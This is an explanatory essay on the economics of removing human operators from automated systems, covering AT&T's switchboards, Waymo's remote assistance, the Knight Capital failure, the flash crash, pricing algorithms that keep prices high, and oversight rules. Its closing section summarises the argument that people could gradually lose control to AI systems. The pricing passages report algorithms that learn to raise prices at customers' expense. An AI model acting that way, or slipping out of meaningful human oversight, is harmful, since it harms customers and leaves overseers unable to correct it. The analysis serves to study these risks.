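Even if a firm correctly estimates a machine's price, its error rate and the cost of checking it, the firm may still struggle to remove an operator whose work affects the rest of the business. The American telephone company AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 but did not finish replacing its switchboard operators until 1978.

### AT&T's switchboards

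Operators in early telephone exchanges connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was a competitor's wife and was diverting his calls. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) used AT&T's archives to work out why the company took so long to adopt automatic switching.

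AT&T's trials of automatic switching in the early 1900s found no real savings and no better service than operators gave. About a decade later, the switches matched operators on connection times and error rates. In 1917 AT&T's engineers compared automatic and manual switching on speed, accuracy, cost, versatility, customer opinion and the difficulty of finding staff. They recommended automatic switching for local calls in large cities with several exchanges, and expected it to reduce the number of operators needed by 70–80%.

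AT&T's first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial telephones made up 32% of the company's total by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed on 4 June 1978.

According to AT&T's records, the company automated because manual service was complex, operators were scarce and wages were rising. Complexity grew much faster than the number of customers, because the number of possible connections between subscribers follows the same *n*(*n* − 1)/2 formula as links between pairs of computer systems. A city with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections. Operators in a big city had to learn more exchange names, reach more of the switchboard and pass more calls to colleagues, so each call took more work.

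This growth led to the shortage. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the US, and more than half its staff were operators. According to a 1930 internal memorandum, the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities. AT&T contributed to the shortage by hiring only women who met narrow criteria for background and behaviour.

The evidence that wages drove automation is weaker. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women had jobs did not automate sooner, although employment is only a rough guide to wages. AT&T seems to have worried less about the cost of each operator than about how many more it would need. Human error mattered little, since the machines of 1917 were only about as accurate as the operators.

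### What else the operators did

The operator who answered a call also timed it, wrote the billing ticket and helped callers who didn't know the number or couldn't get through. Other operators looked up numbers, set up long-distance calls and dealt with faults. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories, prices and accounts assuming that a person would handle every call.

Numbering was one of the least obvious problems. A caller in a large city asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but a dial could send only digits. AT&T solved this by printing letters next to the numbers on the dial, so callers could dial the first letters of the exchange's name.

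AT&T also had to replace handsets and directories, rewire exchanges and sometimes put up new buildings. It needed equipment to pass calls between manual and automatic exchanges, new ways to handle emergencies, and regulators' approval for any change in prices. Customers had to learn to dial, so the company taught them through newspapers, radio, cinema and live demonstrations. Converting one exchange typically took two to three years, even after the company had a standard procedure.

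Feigenbaum and Gross measured the effect on staff by comparing census records before and after cities switched to dial. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly 50%. AT&T had forecast a fall of 70–80%, but for larger cities, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. One reason for the smaller fall is that people still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. The remaining operators were older on average, which suggests that their work needed more experience. Telephone companies also hired more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers. Total employment in the industry fell by about 30% in these cities, so a firm that counted only the operators who left would have overestimated its savings.

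### The integral task

Feigenbaum and Gross describe connecting calls as an "integral task", one that many of a firm's other activities depend on, so the firm can't change how it is done without changing them too. A washing machine can replace hand washing without much else changing in the house, but a robot waiter has to fit in with the kitchen, the bill and the customers' pace of eating.

Their model shows why a firm may gain nothing by automating such a task alone. Each activity consists of its own task plus the integral task. Automating either task lowers the activity's cost, but so does using the same technology, manual or automatic, for both. Suppose an activity costs $100 before any savings, automating each task saves $10, and using the same technology for both saves $15.

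| Arrangement | Cost of the activity |
|---|---|
| People do both tasks | $85 |
| A machine does only the integral task | $90 |
| Machines do both tasks | $65 |

Automating only the integral task saves $10 but loses the $15 benefit of matching, so costs rise by $5. Automating both tasks saves $20, but a firm with ten activities has to pay for eleven changes to get that saving in all of them. The firm may therefore do nothing for years and then change almost everything at once.

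The model fits what happened at AT&T, but Feigenbaum and Gross did not estimate its values, so it can't show how much of the delay came from mismatched technology. AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, with little competitive pressure to move faster. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that regulation rewarded investment in equipment, and that Britain (1912–1976) and Australia (1912–1991) took just as long. But both had state-run telephone services, so weak competition may have slowed all three countries.

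*The Orchestration Gap* (2026) makes a similar argument about modern firms. It argues that automation has stalled in complex industries because they lack a system for coordinating entangled steps, not because they lack capable machines. It proposes software that routes work, blocks infeasible outputs, sends some decisions to people and gains autonomy in stages. The design is plausible but still needs testing, since the paper does not measure the saving at each stage.

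### Why small exchanges waited

Most of AT&T's delay in automating its telephone exchanges came after it knew how to do it. The Depression and the Second World War slowed the work, but Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the delay to the small savings available in small towns. They assume that the cost of manual service grows with the number of possible connections between subscribers, so automating an exchange with ten times as many subscribers would save about a hundred times as much.

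Suppose automatic switching saves one cent a year per possible connection, and the equipment costs $20 a year per subscriber.

| Subscribers | Yearly saving | Yearly cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| 4,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| 40,000 | $8,000,000 | $800,000 |

Automating a telephone exchange pays only above about 4,000 subscribers. If the price of equipment halves, the threshold falls to 2,000, so automation spreads to smaller towns as the technology gets cheaper. Counting every possible connection probably exaggerates the advantage of large exchanges, because operators handled only the calls people made.

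Larger cities tended to automate earlier, which fits this explanation. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some automatic switching, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the rest. The last exchange to be automated served an island of about 2,000 people.

Some independent companies did the opposite and installed Strowger's switches in small rural exchanges, where it was hard to keep an operator on duty day and night. A small exchange could save a lot on night shifts, even though it could save little on each call.

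### O-ring automation

Tasks can also depend on one another within a single job. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so if one task goes badly enough, good work on the others is worth little. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

In the model Imas describes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks, and the quality of each task rises with the time spent on it. A machine can take over a task at a fixed quality, which frees the worker to spend longer on the rest.

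Suppose a worker has six hours for three tasks. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the three qualities. If the worker spends two hours on each task, output is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If a machine does one task at quality 2, the worker can spend three hours on each of the others, and output rises to 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. Even if the machine's quality is only 1, half what the worker achieved, output is 1 × 3 × 3 = 9, which still exceeds the original 8.

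The next table shows what happens as the machine improves. The last column shows the output the firm would lose if it also replaced the worker on the final task.

| Machine quality | Machine does two tasks, worker does one | Machine does all three | Added by the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 54 | 27 | 27 |
| 4 | 96 | 64 | 32 |
| 5 | 150 | 125 | 25 |
| 6 | 216 | 216 | 0 |

Without machines, the worker produced 8. At first, better machines make the worker more valuable, because the worker's remaining task multiplies a larger output. Above quality 4, the worker's contribution falls, and at quality 6 it disappears. The firm should remove the worker once the contribution is worth less than the wage minus the price of one more machine. A worker whose value has been rising for years could therefore lose their job after a fairly small improvement.

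This makes wages hard to predict. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, notes that a worker may contribute more even as the firm's alternative to that worker improves. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the same change for a whole economy. The value of labour grows with output as long as some necessary tasks need people, but if machines can do every task, a person's work is worth only the computing it saves.

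In the model, firms can also gain by automating several tasks together. Suppose the machine has quality 3 and costs the equivalent of 20 units of output per task. Automating one task leaves 27 − 20 = 7 units, less than the original 8. Automating two leaves 54 − 40 = 14. A firm that considered one task at a time would buy no machines and miss the gain. Firms also gain from automating tasks together in Demirer and colleagues' chaining model, but because fewer checks are needed.

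Full automation is most likely to be worthwhile when a job has few tasks, because the firm saves the wage only if it automates all of them. Suppose a worker costs $60,000 a year and automating each task costs $15,000. For a job with two tasks, full automation costs $30,000 and saves $60,000. For a job with five, it costs $75,000, so the firm should keep the worker. Imas concludes that automation threatens truck drivers more than management consultants, although AI can already help with more of a consultant's tasks. This prediction depends on counting the tasks correctly. Truck driving may involve more tasks than it appears to, as AT&T found when it tried to automate the telephone operator's job, which had also looked like one task.

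A firm may need fewer workers even if each one becomes more valuable. Imas points out that this depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Dutt, in *How to AI?*, gives the example of cash machines, which reduced the number of tellers in each bank branch but made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches, and the total number of tellers rose for about 25 years. Mobile banking later reduced the need for branches.

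#### A soldering robot

A factory trial shows how a worker's other tasks can limit the gain from a machine. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), an operator making electric motors dipped circuit boards (73 seconds), soldered cables (163 seconds) and checked finished motors (84 seconds). A robot took over the soldering while the operator did the rest. The researchers estimated that this stage could then handle 81–99% more motors.

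Output from the whole production process would rise by only about 5%, because making a motor takes 53 minutes in total. A faster robot would barely help, since the operator's other two jobs still take 156 seconds per motor. The robot failed twice in 324 operations, and the failures took 94 seconds to repair, which added only about 0.5% to the production time.

### Exceptions take longer than routine cases

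Operators also handle exceptions, which usually take longer than routine work. Suppose 90% of a firm's invoices take a clerk 4 minutes each and the other 10% take 24 minutes, for an average of 6 minutes. Software that handles every routine invoice removes 90% of the cases but only 60% of the work. A firm that multiplies the number of automated invoices by the average time will overestimate the time saved by 50%.

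The remaining cases may also need a more experienced and better-paid clerk, as they did at AT&T. If that clerk costs 50% more per hour than the one who used to handle the hard invoices, the labour saving falls from 60% to 40%.

### Remote assistance for driverless cars

A robotaxi has no driver to handle exceptions, so its operator employs remote workers to help when the software's confidence is low. At Waymo, the car sends a request, and an available worker answers a question or suggests a path. The exchange normally takes seconds. The software keeps driving throughout and can reject the advice.

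Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one worker for every 43 cars. But many of those cars are parked or charging at any moment. Waymo's fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, so if moving cars average 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 are moving at once, or 17 per worker.

Waymo was also providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. The cars clearly don't each have a remote driver. But these 70 people are only part of the labour that replaces taxi drivers, because the figure excludes the mechanics, cleaners and other staff who keep the fleet running.

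Other ratios are much lower or unknown. According to the website Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, partly because they feared job losses among taxi drivers, but have since relaxed the rule. A ratio set by law is therefore a poor measure of how much help the cars need.

Companies also differ in what they let remote workers do. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks accept only information and advice. If nobody answers a request, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's remote workers can drive a car themselves as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car out of a freeway lane at 2 miles an hour, but as of February had used it only in training.

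These details come from an investigation by US Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies in early 2026. All seven refused to disclose how often people intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how quickly the need for help is falling.

Motional's reply to Markey shows how a percentage can mislead without a total. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved getting around unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026, that share was about 6%. The drop could mean that total interactions fell by 89% while the number of other interactions stayed the same, or that the total stayed the same while other interactions became more than nine times as common. Motional says its vehicles got better at avoiding obstacles, so some improvement is likely.

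Remote workers also make mistakes. The companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is enough to show that firms shouldn't rely on the software to reject all bad advice.

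### California's freeway ban

Remote assistance of this kind works only if the software detects that it needs help. Suppose one ride in 1,000 meets a road closure, and the software recognises 99% of closures. At 400,000 rides a week, the cars meet 400 closures and drive into four of them without sending a request. Hiring more remote workers would not prevent these four errors.

Construction zones have been a persistent problem for Waymo on freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a closure on Highway 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Highway 280. In both cases, the lane markings did not reliably show where a car could go, and drivers had to respond to what people on the road were doing.

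California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo's resulting pause in freeway rides was its second of the year (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, 2026, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*).

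The ban is consistent with Waymo's good crash record, because a system can be safer than people on average and still handle a particular exception worse than most drivers would.

A firm could reduce this risk by having someone watch the whole fleet. A controller who saw one car enter a closed stretch of road could keep the others off it. Waymo's remote workers answer requests and do not monitor cars continuously, whereas Zoox told Markey that its remote staff monitor its fleet. Zoox also reduces the number of available robotaxis if its remote staff are overloaded, which is a sensible precaution in case many cars need help at once.

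### Hidden work

Waymo describes its service as fully autonomous, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey says the public was largely unaware of the workers behind driverless cars before its investigation. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) says these workers are typically "a small army of human overseers". About half of Waymo's overseers are in the Philippines.

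This work is only partly hidden, since Waymo had published a description of remote assistance in 2024. But passengers don't see the workers, and the companies keep secret how often the workers help. A firm deciding whether to copy a rival's service that appears to run without people may therefore underestimate *M*, the machine's cost, by leaving out the staff its own version would need.

Katzenbach, Pentzold and Viejo Otero (2024), in *Smoothing Out Smart Tech’s Rough Edges*, argue that hidden human work is a permanent part of automation. They studied supermarket self-checkouts, where customers do the scanning, and social media moderation, where people review content alongside software. In both cases, some of the work moved to less visible people, such as unpaid customers or low-paid moderators.

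Their claim of permanence is too strong for some tasks. Motional's software now handles most of the obstacles that once needed a person, and nobody plugs in wires to connect local calls any more. The observation that work often moves to customers is better supported. AT&T's customers took over part of the operator's job when they began dialling their own calls, and some businesses may have hired secretaries to do the dialling.

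### Firms that brought people back

Some firms have restored staff after automating. News reports of these reversals are useful for showing what went wrong, particularly whether the technology failed or customers preferred a person. They can't show how common reversals are, because automated systems that keep working rarely make the news.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice system, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The staff union said calls were increasing and managers were having to answer them. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised, and admitted it had been wrong to consider the jobs unnecessary.

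Customers' preferences mattered more at Booths, a supermarket chain in northern England, which announced in November 2023 that it was removing self-checkouts from all but two of its stores. Its managing director told the BBC that customers found the machines slow, unreliable and impersonal. Better machines could be faster and more reliable, but they would not resolve the complaint that self-checkout is impersonal.

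The payments company Klarna had both problems. In February 2024 it said that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that putting too much weight on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the assistant for most of the work. The assistant may still have saved the company money.

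A firm can separate the two causes by offering customers a choice between a person and a machine that are equally quick and accurate. If customers still choose the person, better technology alone won't change their minds, and the firm can consider charging more for human service. If they choose the machine, a return to human staff may last only until the technology improves.

Preferences can change too. Some of AT&T's customers were upset at having to dial their own calls, but the company never went back to manual switching. It had waited until the machines matched its operators on speed and accuracy, taught its customers to use them, and kept people for the calls the machines couldn't handle.

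## Costs to others, liability and competition

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank brought people back because poor service was hurting their own customers. A firm has much less reason to reconsider automation when its failures harm people who are not its customers.

Suppose an operator costs a chemical plant $100,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $50 million accident from 1% to 0.5%. The operator prevents an average of $250,000 of damage a year, so society is $150,000 better off with the operator. The firm's own gain depends on how much of the damage it would have to pay for.

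| Share of the damage the firm bears | Operator's yearly value to the firm | Firm's net gain from keeping the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $50,000 | −$50,000 |
| 40% | $100,000 | $0 |
| 60% | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| 100% | $250,000 | $150,000 |

A firm removes the operator if it bears 20% of the damage, but not if it bears all of it. The simplest reason a firm would bear only a small share is that it can't pay more. A company with $10 million in assets can lose only $10 million, even if a court orders it to pay $50 million. Victims may also be unable to prove what harmed them, or may each lose too little to sue.

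Too much liability causes firms to make the opposite mistake and keep a post that costs society more than it saves. If the operator lowers the chance of an accident by only 0.1 percentage points, that prevents an expected $50,000 of damage a year. A firm that expects to pay three times the damage would value the operator at $150,000 a year and keep the post.

Courts often make a firm pay only if it took too little care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss, and decided that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours. The chemical firm would be careless under that test if it removed its operator, because the $100,000 burden of keeping the operator is less than the $250,000 expected loss. But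 the test works only if the court can estimate the half percentage point, and the firm still can't pay more than it has.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker involved in about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

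Knight was installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of them. The new software reused a switch that had activated an old function called Power Peg, and on that server the switch still started Power Peg.

| When | What happened | What could have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers | Deleting the code |
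| 2005 | Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete | Testing Power Peg again |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician copied the new software to seven of the eight servers | A check by a second technician |
| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | An internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Treating the emails as alerts |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened and the eighth server began sending orders without stopping | An automatic limit on the firm's positions |
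| During the next 45 minutes | Staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg there too | A rule to disconnect first and investigate later |

The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, at an average of nearly $150 million a minute. It lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading, though the final figure also depended on the prices at which it later closed the positions.

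A person could easily have stopped the failure before the market opened, because the first email arrived almost an hour and a half before the opening. Stopping it afterwards was much harder. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account where the positions were accumulating had a $2 million limit, which Knight would have passed in about a second at the average pace, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order.

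Someone with the authority to disconnect Knight's system within a minute might have kept the loss to roughly $10 million, and an automatic limit could have kept it far lower. Knight had people supervising the system, but they lacked clear information and a procedure, and they made things worse when they tried to repair it.

Greater liability would probably not have prevented the failure, since Knight already bore most of the loss and a firm can't weigh a risk it hasn't noticed. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks generated live quotes from test data. It fixed that system without asking whether others could also send mistaken orders. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC 2013), less than 3% of what the failure had already cost it.

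Knight's trading also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Some traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones, so part of the effect was to move money between strangers.

### The flash crash

Knight's software was faulty, and copies of faulty software can fail together. But in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, different programs that each worked as intended together produced a collapse. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines every trade that day in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

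At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts are traded per minute, such a program sells 900 a minute and finishes in about 83 minutes. If alarm among traders raises the volume to 40,000, it sells 3,600 a minute and finishes in about 21 minutes.

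Although high volume usually suggests plenty of buyers, traders also create volume by passing the same contracts to one another. A program of this kind can therefore speed up just as lasting buyers become scarce. The firms that buy and resell within the day together never held more than 6,000 contracts, 8% of what the fund wanted to sell.

By 2:45 p.m. the offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The trouble also spread to individual shares and funds, where more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Many of these trades were on behalf of small investors. Most prices had recovered by 3:08 p.m., and exchanges cancelled the trades made at such extreme prices.

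Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, who use programs to buy and sell within moments, did not change how they traded when prices fell. A supervisor watching one of these programs would have seen it behave as it had all week. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that the traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped the fall by pausing E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could change their orders during the pause but not trade, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. The exchange could see that buyers were disappearing across the whole market, which a supervisor at a single firm could not. Adding a supervisor to one firm's program therefore does little about such failures. The firm also has little reason to pay for a better remedy, because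 others bear most of the losses.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Programs can also harm customers without any apparent malfunction. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) describes the concern that competing firms' pricing algorithms may learn to keep prices above the competitive level without being programmed to do so.

Fast automated pricing can help keep prices high without any agreement between firms. Suppose two petrol stations on the same road each earn $1,500 a day at a high price and $1,000 at a low one. A station that cuts its price alone earns $2,000 a day until the other matches it. If the managers check each other's prices once a day, a cut can bring in an extra $500 before the other station responds. If both stations use software that checks every ten minutes, the extra profit is about $3.50, and each station then earns $500 a day less than before, so neither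 has a reason to cut its price. If only one station has the software, it can still profitably undercut its slower rival.

In the best-known field evidence, margins rose in German towns with two competing petrol stations after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did, according to research summarised in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). Another study in the same summary found that all sellers charged more after some adopted faster pricing technology, so speed may also raise prices when only some sellers have it. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) lists further evidence of raised prices, including work on US apartment rents.

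Statistical mistakes can have the same effect as retaliation. Suppose each station's software estimates how its own price affects its sales but ignores the other station's price. If both prices happen to rise together, neither station loses many customers. Each program then estimates that a higher price drives away few customers, and raises the price again.

Simulations suggest that whether pricing algorithms keep prices high depends heavily on how firms set them up. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), when firms chose the settings of a common type of learning algorithm purely in their own interest, prices fluctuated around the competitive level and profits were only slightly higher than under competition. Prices stayed high only when the settings suited both firms jointly. Laboratory demonstrations may therefore exaggerate the danger if the researchers choose the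 settings for both sides. This does not account for the higher margins at real petrol stations, but nobody knows how common such cases are.

Two managers who fixed prices by telephone would be breaking the law, but their firms may legally reach the same prices by other means, such as pricing software, because, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes, the law on collusion focuses on explicit agreements. One proposal would require firms to show that their software maximises their own profit given what competitors charge, which would rule out settings designed to keep everyone's prices high.

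A firm testing pricing software will count a higher margin as a benefit of automation. For society, most of the increase is a transfer from customers, and the sales prevented by the higher price are a loss.

### What the rules require

A rule can change the firm's decision by fining it for removing the operator. The plant that bears 20% of the damage saves $50,000 a year by removing the operator. If it also faces a one-in-five chance each year of a $500,000 fine for doing so, the expected penalty is $100,000 a year, which is more than the saving, so it keeps the operator. The fine could deter the plant even though the plant could never pay for the accident.

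| Rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People who can understand, override and stop a high-risk AI system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| US market access rule | Automatic limits on orders, regular reviews and a yearly certificate from the chief executive | Took effect in 2011 |
| Two-pilot requirement | Two pilots on large commercial aircraft | A European study published in 2025 did not support relaxing it |

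#### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats a use of AI as high-risk if it could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. For most systems, this requires a person on the loop but doesn't require anyone to approve each decision. When AI identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

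*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that overseers should also be able to interpret the system's output and stay aware of automation bias. A firm can easily warn overseers about automation bias in a manual, but it is more important, and much harder, to show that they catch errors.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI don't bind firms yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the EU amended the law in 2026 and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026.

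The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendments mainly delayed these demands and left the problem unsolved. Because of the delay, a bank replacing loan officers in December 2026 can legally go ahead without the overseers that Article 14 describes. It may have to add them later, though, which would probably cost more than designing the system for them from the start.

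#### Automatic limits on trading

The US market access rule, which Knight broke, relies mainly on machines to control machines. Under it, a broker's systems must block mistaken orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, before they reach the market. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. People are accountable for the controls but don't have to approve individual orders, which would be impractical at 1,500 trades a second.

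#### Two pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed flying large airliners with fewer people at the controls. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied two versions. In the first, one pilot handles long stretches of the cruise alone while the other sleeps. In the second, the aircraft has only one pilot for the whole flight.

In June 2025 AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reported that EASA had concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot is as safe as two. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the unsolved problems as incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking. AFM's headline goes further than the study, because EASA said that more research and new technology were needed and did not show that a single pilot would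 be less safe.

The two-pilot requirement puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a pilot, and that proof can be very hard to provide. Suppose each pilot becomes incapacitated on one flight in 100,000, independently of the other. Both would then be incapacitated on one flight in 10 billion. To match this, an airliner with one pilot would need an automatic landing system that fails in no more than one emergency in 100,000. Engineers relying on tests alone would need about 300,000 successful landings in a row to show this with 95% confidence.

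Most firms that deploy AI agents face no such burden. They can remove the operator first and find out afterwards how often the agent fails. That is reasonable for processing invoices, where a firm can correct most mistakes, but not for flying airliners.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A regulator can also let a firm remove people gradually as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, published that month in Becker's Hospital Review, described the pilot's stages.

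| Patients | What the doctor does | Position of the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | In the loop |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards | On the loop, with a delay |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Out of the loop for most patients |

The number of patients limits what doctors can learn from each stage. If they find no serious mistakes in the first 100 cases, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%. After 500 cases without one, they can be equally confident that it is below about 0.6%. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing in those 500 cases.

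This is probably acceptable for acne, because the AI system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. The limited harm from a mistake justifies the stages as much as the doctors' review does. The same 500 patients would be far too few for a drug that could kill one person in 1,000. Any such scheme also needs a rule for going back a stage if the weekly sample reveals problems, since a new version of the software may behave differently from the one the doctors approved.

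### A person to take the blame

One objection to requiring a human is that the person may protect the firm instead of the public. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". An operator with little real control can absorb the blame for a machine's failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

A firm can profit from this. Suppose the chemical plant has a 1% yearly chance of a $50 million accident, for an expected loss of $500,000, and the firm would bear 60% of it. The firm hires a supervisor for $40,000 a year who has neither the time nor the information to prevent an accident, but whom it could blame afterward to reduce its share to 40%. This would cut its expected liability by $100,000 a year, while the public would be no safer and victims would recover less.

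The law can encourage such appointments. Wilson and colleagues point out that EU data protection law gives people certain rights over a decision only when it is based "solely" on automated processing. A clerk who clicks "approve" could take the decision outside that definition. The UK's data protection regulator says that human input must be meaningful, but Wilson and colleagues find that developers and sellers of these systems rarely explain how to achieve this.

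A senior person can sign a compliance document without noticing that it is inadequate. In March 2012, five months before Knight's failure, its chief executive signed the certificate that the market access rule required. It stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and the chief executive did not notice that it should have certified that the controls complied. Eight senior employees had already signed a report with a similar mistake.

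The objection applies most strongly to weak human checks, such as approving an agent's hundredth command of the day, and much less to the second pilot, who has training, working controls and time to use them, and would also be in the crash. Legislators could reduce the problem by making firms pay for the damage whether or not an employee approved the decision. A firm would then gain nothing from a powerless supervisor, and would keep a supervisor only if that person prevented enough accidents to justify the expense.

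### The two-firm game

A firm that would prefer to keep its operators may feel unable to while its competitors remove theirs. Game theory can make this argument precise. Suppose two delivery firms, A and B, each choose whether to keep the people who supervise their vehicles. The table shows each firm's yearly profit in this invented example.

| | B keeps operators | B removes operators |
|---|---|---|
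| A keeps operators | A: $10 million, B: $10 million | A: $6 million, B: $12 million |
| A removes operators | A: $12 million, B: $6 million | A: $8 million, B: $8 million |

A earns $2 million more by removing its operators, whether or not B removes its own. If B keeps them, A gains because it can cut prices and win customers. B is in the same position, so both remove their operators and each earns $8 million, although each would have earned $10 million if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The savings on wages go to customers through lower prices, and both firms have to pay for more accidents.

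Together the firms earn $4 million less, but society as a whole doesn't necessarily lose. If customers save $5 million and nobody else is affected, society is $1 million better off, and an agreement to keep the operators would only protect profits. If accidents also cost bystanders $3 million a year, society is $2 million worse off. The argument for intervention therefore depends on the harm to bystanders, which is not in the table.

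A promise between the firms to keep their operators would be fragile, because each would gain $2 million by breaking it. Competition authorities might also object to it. A penalty of more than $2 million on any firm that removes its operators would make keeping them the better choice for both firms.

The game also assumes that the first firm to remove its operators gains an advantage. Gwern's argument about speed is one reason it might, but the advantage may be very small where faster decisions bring no extra business and checking is cheap.

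### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the competition argument from firms to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose control over their future because organisations keep replacing them with machines that do the work better, even if no AI system seizes power.

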